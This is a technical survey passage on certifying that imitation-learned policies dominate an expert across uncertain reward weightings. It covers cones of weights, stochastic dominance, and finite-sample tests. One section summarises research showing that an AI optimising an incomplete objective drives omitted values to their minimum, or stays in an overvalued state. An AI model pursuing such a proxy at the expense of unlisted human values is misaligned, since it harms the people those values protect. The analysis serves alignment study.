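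In general, no finite list of weightings is enough to check that two distributions match, because for any such list there is a distribution that matches a Gaussian under every weighting on the list but still differs from it. Fraiman and colleagues prove that a finite list is enough if both distributions are elliptical, a family that includes the Gaussians. In that case, comparing each feature alone and the sum of each pair of features is sufficient. This takes $(K^2+K)/2$ comparisons for $K$ features, or 55 for ten features.

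In practice only one or two signs are likely to be in doubt. To dominate the expert, the imitator then has to match it on the doubtful features but can still improve on the others. For example, if nobody knows whether passengers like conversation, a courier that talks exactly as the expert does and scores one point more for punctuality on every trip still dominates the expert.

Limiting the size of the doubtful weight also helps, because the imitator no longer has to match the expert on conversation. Suppose punctuality has a weight of 1 and conversation has a weight between −1/2 and 1/2. If the imitator leads the expert by $d_1$ on average punctuality and by $d_2$ on average conversation, its average reward is at least as high as the expert's throughout this range whenever $|d_2|\le 2d_1$.

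### What the signs are worth

A driving simulation by Syed and Schapire illustrates how much a learner can gain from knowing the signs. The features recorded speed, collisions and leaving the road, and the designers fixed in advance which direction was good. One expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and went off the road on purpose, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's matching method reproduced both figures. Syed and Schapire's algorithm learned from the same demonstrations to drive at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events.

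The algorithm learned exactly the same behavior without demonstrations, so the signs probably account for the whole improvement. Given a better expert, who drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, it drove just as fast and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

The bad driver also shows that the guarantee about the expert's unknown reward can fail when the assumed signs differ from the demonstrator's. This driver wanted collisions, so the imitator did much worse by the driver's own standard. That failure is acceptable here, but a learner that counts speed as good in all weather would also treat a good driver's slowing down in fog as a mistake and override it.

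### A narrower range of weightings

Sometimes the designer knows more than the signs. The courier company might know that punctuality matters to every customer at least as much as comfort, so that $w_1\ge w_2\ge 0$. These weightings form a cone, meaning that adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another allowed weighting. Its edges are (1,0) and (1/2,1/2), and every allowed weighting is a non-negative combination of the two:

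$$w=\lambda_1(1,0)+\lambda_2\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)\ \Longrightarrow\ w\cdot d=\lambda_1 d_1+\lambda_2\,\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}.$$

If the imitator's average reward is at least the expert's on both edges, it is therefore at least the expert's throughout the cone.

The same argument works for any cone with finitely many edges. *Vector Optimization with Gaussian Process Bandits* (2024) starts instead with a cone of feature differences that count as improvements. Ordinary Pareto dominance is the case where a difference counts as an improvement if no feature decreases. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) proves that if the cone of improvements has finitely many flat faces, finitely many weightings generate all the weightings that respect it.

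The number of edges can be small. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra mention a range whose corners are (1,0,…,0), (1,1,0,…,0) and so on up to (1,1,…,1). These are the edges when the designer can rank the features by importance but knows nothing else about the weights. Dominance of averages then takes only $K$ checks. The lead on the most important feature must be at least zero, and so must the total lead on the top two features, the top three, and so on up to all $K$.

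When all non-negative weightings are allowed, the learned courier that always scores (3,0) fails even Pareto dominance of averages, because its comfort is 0 and the expert's averages 1.5. The table shows the effect of changing the weight on punctuality.

| Weight on punctuality | Learned courier's reward | Expert's possible rewards | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 or 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
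| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 or 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |

When the weight is at least 0.5, a (3,0) trip is worth at least as much as either kind of expert trip. So for every weighting in the cone, this courier does at least as well as every demonstration on every run. It failed even the loosest criterion when all weightings were allowed, but it passes the strictest once half of them are ruled out.

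We can reuse the earlier theorems by replacing the original features with the rewards on the edges, which in this case are punctuality and the average of punctuality and comfort. Every allowed weighting of the old features is a non-negative weighting of the new ones. Syed and Schapire's game, for example, can be played on the new features without any other change.

### Edges are not enough for stochastic dominance

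The edge check does not work for first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose the imitator's trips score (0,2) or (1,0) and the expert's trips score (0,1) or (1,1), each with probability 1/2.

| Weighting | Imitator's reward | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 or 1/2 | 1/2 or 1 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 2/3 for certain | 1/3 or 1 |

The two policies tie at both edges of the range of weightings. At the weighting (2/3, 1/3), which lies between the edges, a customer who needs a reward of 1 gets it from the expert half the time and never from the imitator. Adding 0.1 to all the imitator's scores makes it strictly better at both edges, but that customer still never gets a reward of 1 from it.

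If the two policies swap roles, the edge check fails for second-order dominance too. At (2/3,1/3), the new imitator earns 1/3 or 1, while the new expert always earns 2/3. Checking Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra's finite list of weightings would reveal this, because the list includes the edges and also this weighting, where the new expert's trips tie.

If the features are independent, checking dominance on each one separately is enough to establish it for all non-negative weightings. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra show that this also holds for second-order dominance. Independence helps less when the weightings are limited to a narrower cone, because the rewards on different edges of the cone share features and so are usually dependent.

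For first-order dominance, the edge check can then fail even though the features themselves are independent. Suppose punctuality is 0 or 1 with equal probability for both policies. The expert's comfort is 0 or 2 with equal probability, while the imitator's is 0, 1 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The policies tie on punctuality, and the imitator dominates on punctuality plus comfort. But suppose a customer counts comfort half as much as punctuality and needs a total of at least 1. The expert satisfies this customer 75% of the time and the imitator only 62.5%.

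A single coupling that orders the rewards on all the edges at once is sufficient. If, on every edge, the imitator's outcome is at least as good as the outcome paired with it, then it is at least as good under every weighting in the cone.

### If the assumed cone is too narrow

For averages, a small mistake about the range does little harm. Suppose the imitator does at least as well on average throughout the assumed range, but a customer's weighting $w$ lies outside it, and $v$ is the nearest weighting inside. Then

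$$w\cdot d\ \ge\ -\,\|w-v\|_1\,\max_k|d_k|,$$

where $\|w-v\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between the weights. For the (3,0) courier and a customer who puts 0.4 on punctuality, the differences add up to 0.2 and the largest gap between the averages is 1.5. The bound allows a loss of 0.3, which is exactly what this customer loses.

Guarantees about thresholds are more sensitive to errors in the range. A customer who puts 0.49 on punctuality gets 1.47 from every (3,0) trip, and either 1.47 or 1.53 from each of the expert's trips. If this customer needs 1.5, switching from the expert's trips to (3,0) trips lowers the chance of a satisfactory trip from 50% to zero, although no trip is worse by more than 0.06. So a designer who wants a guarantee about thresholds should probably make the range somewhat wider than the evidence suggests.

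### How far demonstrations narrow the range

The demonstrations contain evidence about the weights. Suppose the only trips available are (3,0), (0,3) and (2,2), and an expert known to be optimal always chooses (2,2). With weight $w$ on punctuality and $1-w$ on the other feature, this is optimal only if $2\ge 3w$ and $2\ge 3(1-w)$, so $w$ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The choice also determines the signs of the weights. If both features were bad, for example, at least one of (3,0) and (0,3) would be better than (2,2).

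Researchers call the set of rewards that remain possible the feasible reward set. If the expert is optimal, no imitator can earn a higher average than the expert under any reward in this set. To certify an improvement on average, the designer therefore has to allow for an imperfect expert.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* by declaring, for each demonstrator, the maximum amount $\varepsilon$ by which the demonstrator's average reward can fall short of the best possible. Each declaration rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains the rewards that no declaration rules out.

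The original expert courier averages 1.5 under every weighting. If (2,2) trips are available and we declare $\varepsilon=0.5$, the best possible reward is at most 2, which again leaves weights between 1/3 and 2/3. In that range, a (2,2) trip is at least as good as either of the expert's trips, so the learned courier that always scores (2,2) passes every criterion. If we declare $\varepsilon=0.4$, no non-negative weighting is left.

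More demonstrators can only shrink the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new one is sure to shrink it strictly if

$$\varepsilon'\ <\ \frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the new demonstrator's declared level, $Z$ is the set of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and $\alpha$ is the share of time the new one spends outside it. Rewards here sum to one over all state–action pairs, so the scale is small. With 100 pairs already visited and 20% of the time spent on new ones, $\varepsilon'$ has to be below 0.002. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

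They also bound how badly a truly optimal policy can score under any reward left in the set. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and has a low declared level. It can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, provided that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's record excludes it. This second case requires the declared levels to be nearly exact for some of the correct rewards. A poor demonstrator can be more informative than a good one if we know its failings much more precisely.

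Demonstrations can never rule out a reward that is the same for every state and action, because it makes all policies equally good. Kim and colleagues treat this as a problem because they want to pick one reward and train on it. It matters less for a certificate, because every policy passes under a constant reward. Sparse rewards, which depend on only a few states and actions, can still make the certificate hard to pass.

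All of this assumes that the declared levels allow for the true reward. A customer who puts a weight of 0.9 on punctuality could get 2.7 from a (3,0) trip, so the expert falls short by 1.2 for this customer. Declaring 0.5 would exclude this customer without any warning.

The method also assumes that the demonstrators share at least one reward. Suppose two optimal experts choose (3,0) and (0,3). The first choice requires a weight of at least 2/3 on punctuality and the second requires at most 1/3, so no weight satisfies both. If the demonstrators have their own weightings, as Ziebart and colleagues allow, the certificate has to cover both ranges. For averages, it also has to cover everything between them, which brings back the full non-negative range. Demonstrations therefore narrow the range much less when the experts disagree, and hardly at all when they differ most.

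### Asking for preferences instead

Comparisons between trips can narrow the range too. A customer who prefers (2,2) to (3,0) must give punctuality a weight below 2/3, if the answer contains no error. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, allow for errors in the answers. In their model, the probability of preferring one option rises with its lead in weighted reward, so answers are nearly random when the two options have similar weighted rewards. They estimate several weightings and take the cone these generate.

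The number of comparisons needed grows as $d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ for $d$ features, an error of $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of failure, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The compared options must also differ in enough ways. If all the trips are equally comfortable, for example, the answers contain no information about comfort.

Their guarantee, for which they give only a proof sketch, is that every weighting in the estimated cone is close to some weighting in the true cone. The true cone may still contain weightings that are far from any estimate, so the guarantee is not enough to certify a policy. If half the customers care only about punctuality and half only about comfort, an estimate containing only the punctuality weighting (1,0) satisfies the definition perfectly, but a policy certified on it could ignore comfort altogether. A certificate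 needs the estimated cone to cover the true one, which is harder to establish because it means finding every kind of customer.

### Features missing from the list

Suppose the company also cares about a third feature, safety, but did not list it, and every expert trip scores 5 for safety. A learned courier speeds on smooth main roads, so on every trip it scores 3 for punctuality and 3 for comfort but 0 for safety. It dominates every demonstration on the two listed features, but with equal weights on all three features, it earns 2 and the expert earns about 2.67.

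No lead on the listed features is large enough to rule this out. If the true reward is $w\cdot f+u\,g$, where $g$ is safety and $u>0$ its weight, the imitator's average gain is

$$w\cdot d+u\,d_g ,$$

where $d_g$ is the change in average safety. The certificate concerns only the first term. Stochastic dominance has the same gap, since it too compares only the listed features.

A strict lead on the listed features can even be evidence of a loss on an unlisted one. If the expert is on the Pareto front of averages for the complete list, an imitator that strictly dominates the expert on the listed averages must be worse on the average of at least one unlisted feature. Otherwise the imitator would strictly dominate the expert on the complete list, and the expert would not be on the front.

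In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that optimises a function of only some of the $L$ attributes of the world that a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute.

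That need not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is a disaster. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, if some unlisted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually takes the person below that level.

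The theorem's condition fails when the reward and the resources required are both plain sums of the attributes, because trading one attribute for another then leaves the reward unchanged. The theorem can still apply to a linear reward if each further unit of an attribute requires more resources than the last.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but tell the system only about the first two. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Optimising only the first two gives each of them about 7.07 and the others nothing, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, total utility rises at first and then falls as the system optimises those two.

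The theorems concern optimisation that continues indefinitely, and a learner that stops once it dominates the expert may stop well before the damage is severe. But from the start, the learner can make the trade that the theorems rely on, giving up a little of an unlisted feature to gain a little more of a listed one.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even with a complete list of features, a small error in the reward can lead to a bad policy. In its example, reaching a final goal earns a large reward $M$, and a state that is useful only as a step towards that goal earns −1. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state that earns 0. If the training reward gives the intermediate state even $M/20$, the best policy for that reward is to stay there forever, earning a true reward of −1 at every step. An error that is small relative to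 $M$ is enough because optimisation favours policies that stay in the overvalued state.

### Protecting what is not on the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold every unlisted attribute at its starting level, so that a suitable objective on the listed attributes rises only when true utility does. They acknowledge that this is hard when nobody knows what the unlisted attributes are. The second is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough and always optimises the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

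Imitation is a version of the first remedy that needs no list of features, because an exact copy of the expert's policy preserves safety along with everything else. Matching only the listed features does not guarantee this. A near copy preserves most of the expert's safety. For example, if safety runs from 0 to 5, and we can pair the two policies' trajectories so that the two are identical in 90% of the pairs, average safety can fall by at most 0.5. Staying this close to the expert also limits improvement. If punctuality runs from 0 to 3, its average can rise by at most 0.3.

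Demonstrations can also suggest that a feature is missing. The expert courier averages (1.5,1.5) although (2,2) trips are available, and no non-negative weighting makes that optimal. The expert may be imperfect, as Kim and colleagues would allow, or may avoid (2,2) trips because they are dangerous. The punctuality and comfort scores are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the company would have to ask the expert or measure something else.

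## What a finite set of demonstrations can establish

The examples so far treat the expert's distribution as known. A real courier company might have recordings of only 100 trips, and an imitator that compares well with those may compare badly with the expert's other trips. How much the recordings can establish depends on the criterion.

### Averages

Pareto dominance of averages needs the least data. Suppose each of $K$ features lies in a known range of width $B$, and the $n$ demonstrations are independent draws from the expert's behaviour. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, none of the expert's true averages exceeds its sample average by more than

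$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 trips, two features scored from 0 to 3, and $\delta=5\%$, this margin is 0.41. If the recorded trips average (1.5,1.5), we can be 95% confident that both true averages are below 1.91, and therefore that a courier who always scores (2,2) dominates on averages.

The same margin covers every weighting, because a weighted average of the errors cannot exceed the largest error. Adding 20 features would raise the margin only to 0.52. The margin requires a known range, because otherwise a very rare trip with an enormous score could raise the expert's true average without appearing in the recordings.

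### Demonstrations the learner has not seen

Ziebart and colleagues prove two bounds on how often an imitator trained to minimise subdominance will dominate a new demonstration. Their Theorem 6 counts the support vectors, which are the demonstrations that the imitator has not beaten by the full margin on every feature. If $S$ of the $N$ demonstrations are support vectors, then on average over training sets

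$$\gamma\ \ge\ 1-\frac{S}{N},$$

where $\gamma$ is the superhuman percentile among new demonstrations. With 22 support vectors among 100 demonstrations, the bound is 78%.

The reason becomes clear if we leave out one demonstration, retrain on the other 99, and check whether the new imitator dominates the demonstration left out. This is a fair test because the learner never saw that demonstration. If the demonstration was not a support vector, retraining without it gives the same imitator, which still dominates it. So at most 22 of the 100 possible tests fail, one for each support vector. On average, the failure rate in these tests equals the failure rate on new demonstrations after training on 99. The proof assumes that the rate after training on 100 is no higher.

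The argument mainly assumes that old and new demonstrations are independent draws from the same source. A hundred trips by one courier are weak evidence about other couriers, and trips recorded in summer may provide little evidence about trips in winter. The argument also requires that retraining without a harmless demonstration produce the same imitator, but an optimiser that stops at a local optimum may produce a different one.

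The bound is often loose because the imitator may dominate many of the support vectors by less than the margin. Learning the slopes tends to create such cases. Suppose one demonstration beats the imitator by 6 on some feature, and the imitator beats the others by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. With a margin of 1, any slope between 1/4 and 1/3 minimises the total subdominance on that feature. The method of Ziebart and colleagues also penalises steep slopes, so it would choose 1/4. At that slope, the demonstrations that the imitator beats by 1, 2 and 3 are within the margin. Together with the demonstration that beats the imitator, they make at least four support vectors, although the imitator dominates all but one demonstration.

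For the sum form of subdominance, Theorem 6 also gives a separate bound for each feature, based on that feature's own support vectors. The published proof does not seem to cover these separate bounds, because removing a demonstration that is a support vector only for comfort can change the imitator's whole trajectory, including its punctuality. Counting every demonstration that is a support vector for at least one feature avoids the problem.

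Theorem 7 uses the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of the subdominance across $N$ demonstrations. If $\tilde\mu<1$, then

$$\gamma\ \ge\ 1-\frac1N-\frac{N^2-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{(1-\tilde\mu)^2}.$$

Failing to dominate a demonstration means a subdominance of at least 1, so it is enough to bound how often a new value reaches 1. The theorem does this with a version of Chebyshev's inequality for estimated means and standard deviations. If $N=100$ and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.2, then 1 is four standard deviations above the mean. Chebyshev's inequality allows at most one value in 16 to be that far out, and subtracting a further $1/N$ leaves a bound of about 0.93.

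This bound, too, is best read as an average over samples. If the imitator fails to dominate 30% of all demonstrations, about 3% of samples of ten will include none of the demonstrations it fails to dominate. If the imitator beats all ten in such a sample by the full margin or nearly so, the formula gives about 90%, although the true figure is 70%.

Theorem 7 also assumes that the subdominance values are independent draws. Strictly, this requires demonstrations that the learner did not train on, because training selects an imitator that does well on the ones it used. With held-out demonstrations, the company can count how many the imitator dominates. If it dominates 78 of 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that it dominates at least 66% of the population. If it dominates all 100, the company can be 95% confident that it dominates at least 97%, because an imitator with a lower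 rate would dominate all 100 less than 5% of the time. No finite number of successes can establish Pareto dominance over every demonstration the expert might produce.

### The number of features

An exact copy of the expert has an even chance of doing at least as well as a random demonstration on any one continuous feature. If the $K$ features are independent, it does so on all of them with probability

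$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^K,$$

which is 25% for two features and about 1.6% for six. To reach a percentile of 78% with six independent features, an imitator would have to beat about 96% of demonstrations on each one.

These figures change if the features are dependent. For two normally distributed features, a copy dominates a third of demonstrations when the correlation is 0.5 and a sixth when it is −0.5. If one feature always falls when the other rises, a copy dominates none.

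Adding a feature can never raise the percentile, and adding one that depends on pure luck halves it for any imitator that cannot influence the luck, so two percentiles are comparable only if they use the same features. The correction by Shah and colleagues, which divides by the rate at which one demonstration dominates another, helps when there are few features. With 20 independent features, that rate is about one in a million, and usually none of the 9,900 ordered pairs among 100 demonstrations will show dominance.

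### A band around the expert's distribution

For stochastic dominance under a single weighting, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at every threshold at once. If $F$ is the expert's true cumulative distribution and $\hat F_n$ the one observed in $n$ independent demonstrations, then

$$P\Big(\max_t\big|\hat F_n(t)-F(t)\big|>\varepsilon\Big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 demonstrations, setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\varepsilon\approx 0.136$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 takes 738 demonstrations, and reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 18,000.

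The company can usually run the imitator many times in a simulator, so assume it knows the imitator's distribution almost exactly. If half the recorded trips reach some threshold, the imitator must reach it at least 63.6% of the time for the company to conclude from the band that the imitator does at least as well as the expert there. If 90% of the recorded trips reach the threshold, the imitator would have to reach it 103.6% of the time, which is impossible. Thresholds above the best recorded trip are also a problem, because up to 13.6% of the expert's trips might exceed them.

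A better test would not solve this problem. Suppose a test confirms dominance with probability $c$ when the imitator dominates the expert. Consider a second expert who behaves identically except that one trip in a million earns more than the imitator ever can, so the imitator does not dominate this expert. With probability 99.99%, a sample of 100 demonstrations contains no such trip and looks just like a sample from the original expert. The test therefore wrongly confirms dominance with probability at least $0.9999c$, and this bound approaches $c$ as the exceptional trip becomes rarer. If the test must wrongly confirm dominance at most 5% of the time for every expert, then $c$ can be at most 5%.

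The argument requires that rewards higher than any the imitator reaches be possible. It fails if rewards have a known maximum that the imitator often reaches. The same problem exists at the low end of the imitator's own reward distribution, since a finite number of simulated runs cannot rule out a very rare disaster.

A slightly weaker guarantee is available. If the imitator's distribution dominates that of the 100 recorded trips, then with 95% confidence

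$$P(R_I\ge t)\ \ge\ P(R_E\ge t)-0.136\quad\text{for every } t.$$

A passenger with any threshold then loses at most 13.6 percentage points in the chance of a satisfactory trip.

### An exact copy usually fails the sorted comparison

A natural check is to record $n$ runs from each policy, sort both lists by reward, and test whether the imitator's $k$-th lowest reward is at least the expert's $k$-th lowest for every $k$. An exact copy of the expert ties with it, which satisfies stochastic dominance, but the copy passes this check with probability only $1/(n+1)$ if no two rewards are equal.

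To prove this, merge the two lists in increasing order and write I for each of the imitator's rewards and E for each of the expert's. For a copy, all $\binom{2n}{n}$ orders of the letters are equally likely. With two runs each, there are six:

| Order, lowest reward first | Positions where the copy is behind |
|---|---|
| E E I I | 0 |
| E I E I | 0 |
| E I I E | 1 |
| I E E I | 1 |
| I E I E | 2 |
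| I I E E | 2 |

The copy passes in two of the six, a fraction of $1/(2+1)$. In general, it passes exactly when the I's never outnumber the E's at any point, reading from the left.

To count the orders that fail, find the first place where the I's lead by one, and swap every letter after it. What follows that place originally held one more E than I, and now holds one more I than E, so the new sequence has $n+1$ I's and $n-1$ E's. Every sequence with those totals comes from exactly one failing order, because the I's must take the lead somewhere and swapping again restores the original. The number of failing orders is therefore

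$$\binom{2n}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n},$$

which leaves a share of $1/(n+1)$ that pass.

With 100 runs each, a perfect copy of the expert fails about 99% of the time, so failing is very weak evidence against dominance. But if the expert dominates the imitator or ties with it, the imitator passes at most $1/(n+1)$ of the time with $n$ runs each. A pass with 19 or more runs each therefore rules out both of these cases at the 5% level, though it cannot rule out that each policy is better at some thresholds.

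### Checking every weighting at once

A copy is even less likely to pass under several weightings. With two independent features, it passes the sorted comparison on both with probability $1/(n+1)^2$, or about one in 10,000 for 100 runs, and it would also have to pass under every mixed weighting.

The confidence band widens less. If the company picks $m$ weightings in advance and allows each a failure probability of $5\%/m$, the band for 100 demonstrations grows from 0.136 for one weighting to 0.195 for 50 and 0.230 for 1,000. But first-order dominance under the chosen weightings does not guarantee dominance under the weightings between them.

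To cover all weightings, the band must limit the error on every half-space $w\cdot x\ge t$. The number of demonstrations this takes depends on the VC dimension of the half-spaces, the largest number of points from which they can pick out every subset. In $K$ dimensions it is at most $K+1$, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{(K+1)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. When $K$ is large, doubling the number of features therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

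No such band exists for multivariate stochastic dominance, because upper sets can have any number of corners. Suppose the expert's trips score $(x,3-x)$, with $x$ uniform between 0 and 3. The vectors that dominate at least one recorded trip form an upper set that contains every recorded trip, but the next trip has probability zero of landing in it. New trips by a copy of the expert also dominate none of the recorded ones, so no pairing of the two samples can confirm the dominance that holds between the true distributions.

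### Testing for near-dominance

Rioux and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing whether the violation ratio is below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon_0$. With $K$ metrics and no smoothing, the estimated transport cost can converge as slowly as $n^{-1/K}$, so halving the error with nine metrics could take 512 times as much data. They prove that with a fixed amount of smoothing, the error in the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and is approximately normal. The proof assumes that extreme outcomes are rare enough for their size, which excludes the very rare but enormous rewards that make an exact test fail.

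They estimate the standard deviation $\sigma$ by the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the observed data and recomputing the ratio each time. With $n$ runs of one policy and $m$ of the other, the test declares near-dominance at the 5% level if the estimated ratio is at most

$$\varepsilon_0-1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}.$$

For 100 runs each, $\sigma=0.5$ and a tolerance of 0.25, the estimated ratio has to be 0.134 or lower.

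The test treats near-dominance as unproven until the data support it, which is appropriate for a certificate. However, it is unlikely to certify a copy. With one feature and no smoothing, swapping the two samples changes the ratio from $r$ to $1-r$, so a copy's estimated ratio averages 1/2 regardless of the number of runs.

Choosing a tolerance is difficult when there are many candidates, so Rioux and colleagues also rank policies by their average violation ratio against all the others. Their comparison of 12 language models involves 132 ordered pairs, so they tighten the significance level of each test to limit the chance of any false result. When they varied the sample from 100 to 5,000 answers per model, their ranking needed relatively few answers to agree well with ChatGPT's. They also tested two methods that merge the metrics first. The method that ignores dependence between the metrics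 also needed relatively few answers, while the one that estimates their full joint distribution needed many more.

### Metrics on different scales

A minute saved is the same amount of time on any trip, but a rise from 2 to 3 on a comfort scale may not mean the same as a rise from 4 to 5. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues use generalised stochastic dominance to handle metrics that mix these two kinds of scale in *Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement*. One policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the order on each metric and the size of differences where these are meaningful.

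If only the order of values is meaningful on every metric, the criterion is multivariate stochastic dominance. If differences are meaningful on every metric, and the metrics can take any value in their ranges, the only functions left are weighted sums, and the criterion becomes Pareto dominance of averages. Most applications fall between these two cases. Treating differences as meaningful makes more pairs of policies comparable, but the guarantee then no longer covers people whose preferences have thresholds on those metrics.

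Jansen and colleagues test the hypothesis that the expert dominates the imitator. Ideally, a test would reject the hypothesis that the imitator does not dominate the expert, but they explain that this hypothesis is too broad to have a clear worst case against which to control the error. For the hypothesis they use, the worst case is that the two distributions are identical. The test pools the outcomes, randomly divides them into two groups many times, and compares the imitator's actual result with the results from these random divisions. Rejection shows that the expert does not dominate the imitator, but it may be that neither dominates the other. Repeating the test with the roles reversed gives some further evidence about whether the imitator dominates the expert or the two are unranked.

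Sometimes it is enough to show that nothing dominates a candidate. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to the Pareto front that contains every candidate that no other strictly dominates under generalised stochastic dominance (GSD). The paper proves that the GSD-front is never larger than a Pareto front that compares candidates separately on each data set.

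In their example, two classifiers have the following accuracies on four data sets, and the same training speed as each other on each one.

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_2$ | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| $C_3$ | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

$C_2$ and $C_3$ each do better on two data sets, so both are on the Pareto front. But if we pair $C_3$'s results with $C_2$'s in reverse order, $C_3$ scores 0.99 against 0.96 in one pair and ties in the other three, with equal speeds in every pair. The distribution of $C_3$'s results therefore dominates that of $C_2$'s, and only $C_3$ remains on the new front. Someone who will use the classifier only on data like data set 4 should still prefer $C_2$.

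In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied this method to human writing and five decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing the next word from a language model's probabilities. They took 50 prompts with six continuations each and scored the texts with one automatic measure and two human ratings. They conclude that the human text was of superior or equivalent quality. Their test can show that none of the five strategies dominates human writing, which is weaker than showing that human writing dominates them. Two of the paper's authors rated the texts without knowing the source of each one.

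The method also allows for samples that are not quite representative. It recalculates the test's result assuming that some share of the prompts came from an arbitrary other source, which shows how large that share could be before the conclusion changes. A company could use the same approach to check how much its conclusions depend on new trips resembling the recorded ones.

### Center-outward q-dominance

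Testing every pair of policies takes a lot of computation when there are many policies. *Center-Outward q-Dominance* (van der Laag, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead matches each policy's outcomes to a common grid of points in a ball, choosing the assignment with the smallest total squared distance. Central outcomes go to the inner rings and extreme ones to the outer rings. The method then compares outcomes from different policies that are matched to the same grid point. Ranking 12 policies takes 12 such assignments instead of 132 pairwise ones.

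One policy q-dominates another if its outcome is at least as good on every feature at each grid point in the central region that holds a share $q$ of the probability. If this holds for every $q$ below 1, the grid gives the coupling required by Strassen's theorem, so multivariate stochastic dominance follows. If it holds only up to some smaller $q$, there is still a pairing in which the first policy's outcome dominates at least a share $q$ of the time. A policy that fails this test may still dominate, because a different pairing might succeed.

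van der Laag and colleagues also derive a sample size above which true q-dominance will appear in the data with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof, in the extended version of *Center-Outward q-Dominance* (2025), relies on a gap $\Delta$, the smallest lead on any feature at any matched pair of points. Sampling errors of at most $\Delta/2$ in each policy's outcomes cannot reverse such a lead. For two features and the most favourable grid, the required sample grows in proportion to $1/\Delta^8$ when $\Delta$ is small, so halving the lead multiplies it by 256.

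For an exact copy, $\Delta$ is zero and no sample is large enough, as the $1/(n+1)$ result suggests. The formula also contains constants for the smoothness of the true distributions, which a company would not normally know. The threshold limits the chance of missing a dominance that exists, although the paper describes it as controlling the Type I error, which usually means false positives. A certificate needs a limit on the chance of declaring a dominance that does not exist.

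The method was used for ranking, where false positives matter less. On 19 benchmark problems, van der Laag and colleagues compared seven methods for tuning machine-learning models. On one problem, two of the tuning methods almost tied (0.0399 against 0.0400) on hypervolume, a standard score that reduces a set of trade-offs to one number. Ranking by q-dominance separated them, with average ranks of 3.11 and 1.97. It favoured the method with a higher chance of very good results and a slightly higher risk of poor ones.

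They also used q-dominance to select candidates in an evolutionary search on five noisy test problems, evaluating each candidate 64 times. On four of the problems, the search converged significantly faster than when it selected candidates by their averages or by a single evaluation. On the fifth, which seems to be especially sensitive to noise, none of the three methods came close to the best noise-free solutions.

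## Experiments that train for Pareto dominance

Bounds on the superhuman percentile are useful only if training can raise that percentile. Ziebart and colleagues tested whether it can, using the task of moving a computer cursor to a target.

### Pointing a cursor

Twenty people each completed 300 pointing tasks. Each target was a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, at least 200 pixels from the starting point, and the computer recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second. The learner trained on 200 of the tasks and was tested on the other 100.

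The cost features were squared distance from the target, squared velocity and squared acceleration, each added up over the whole movement. Each was measured both along the straight line to the target and at right angles to it, which makes six features. Distance and velocity conflict, because someone who moves quickly spends less time far from the target but has a higher velocity total. If the cursor covers a distance $D$ in $T$ equal steps, its total squared velocity is

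$$T\left(\frac{D}{T}\right)^2=\frac{D^2}{T},$$

which halves when the movement takes twice as long.

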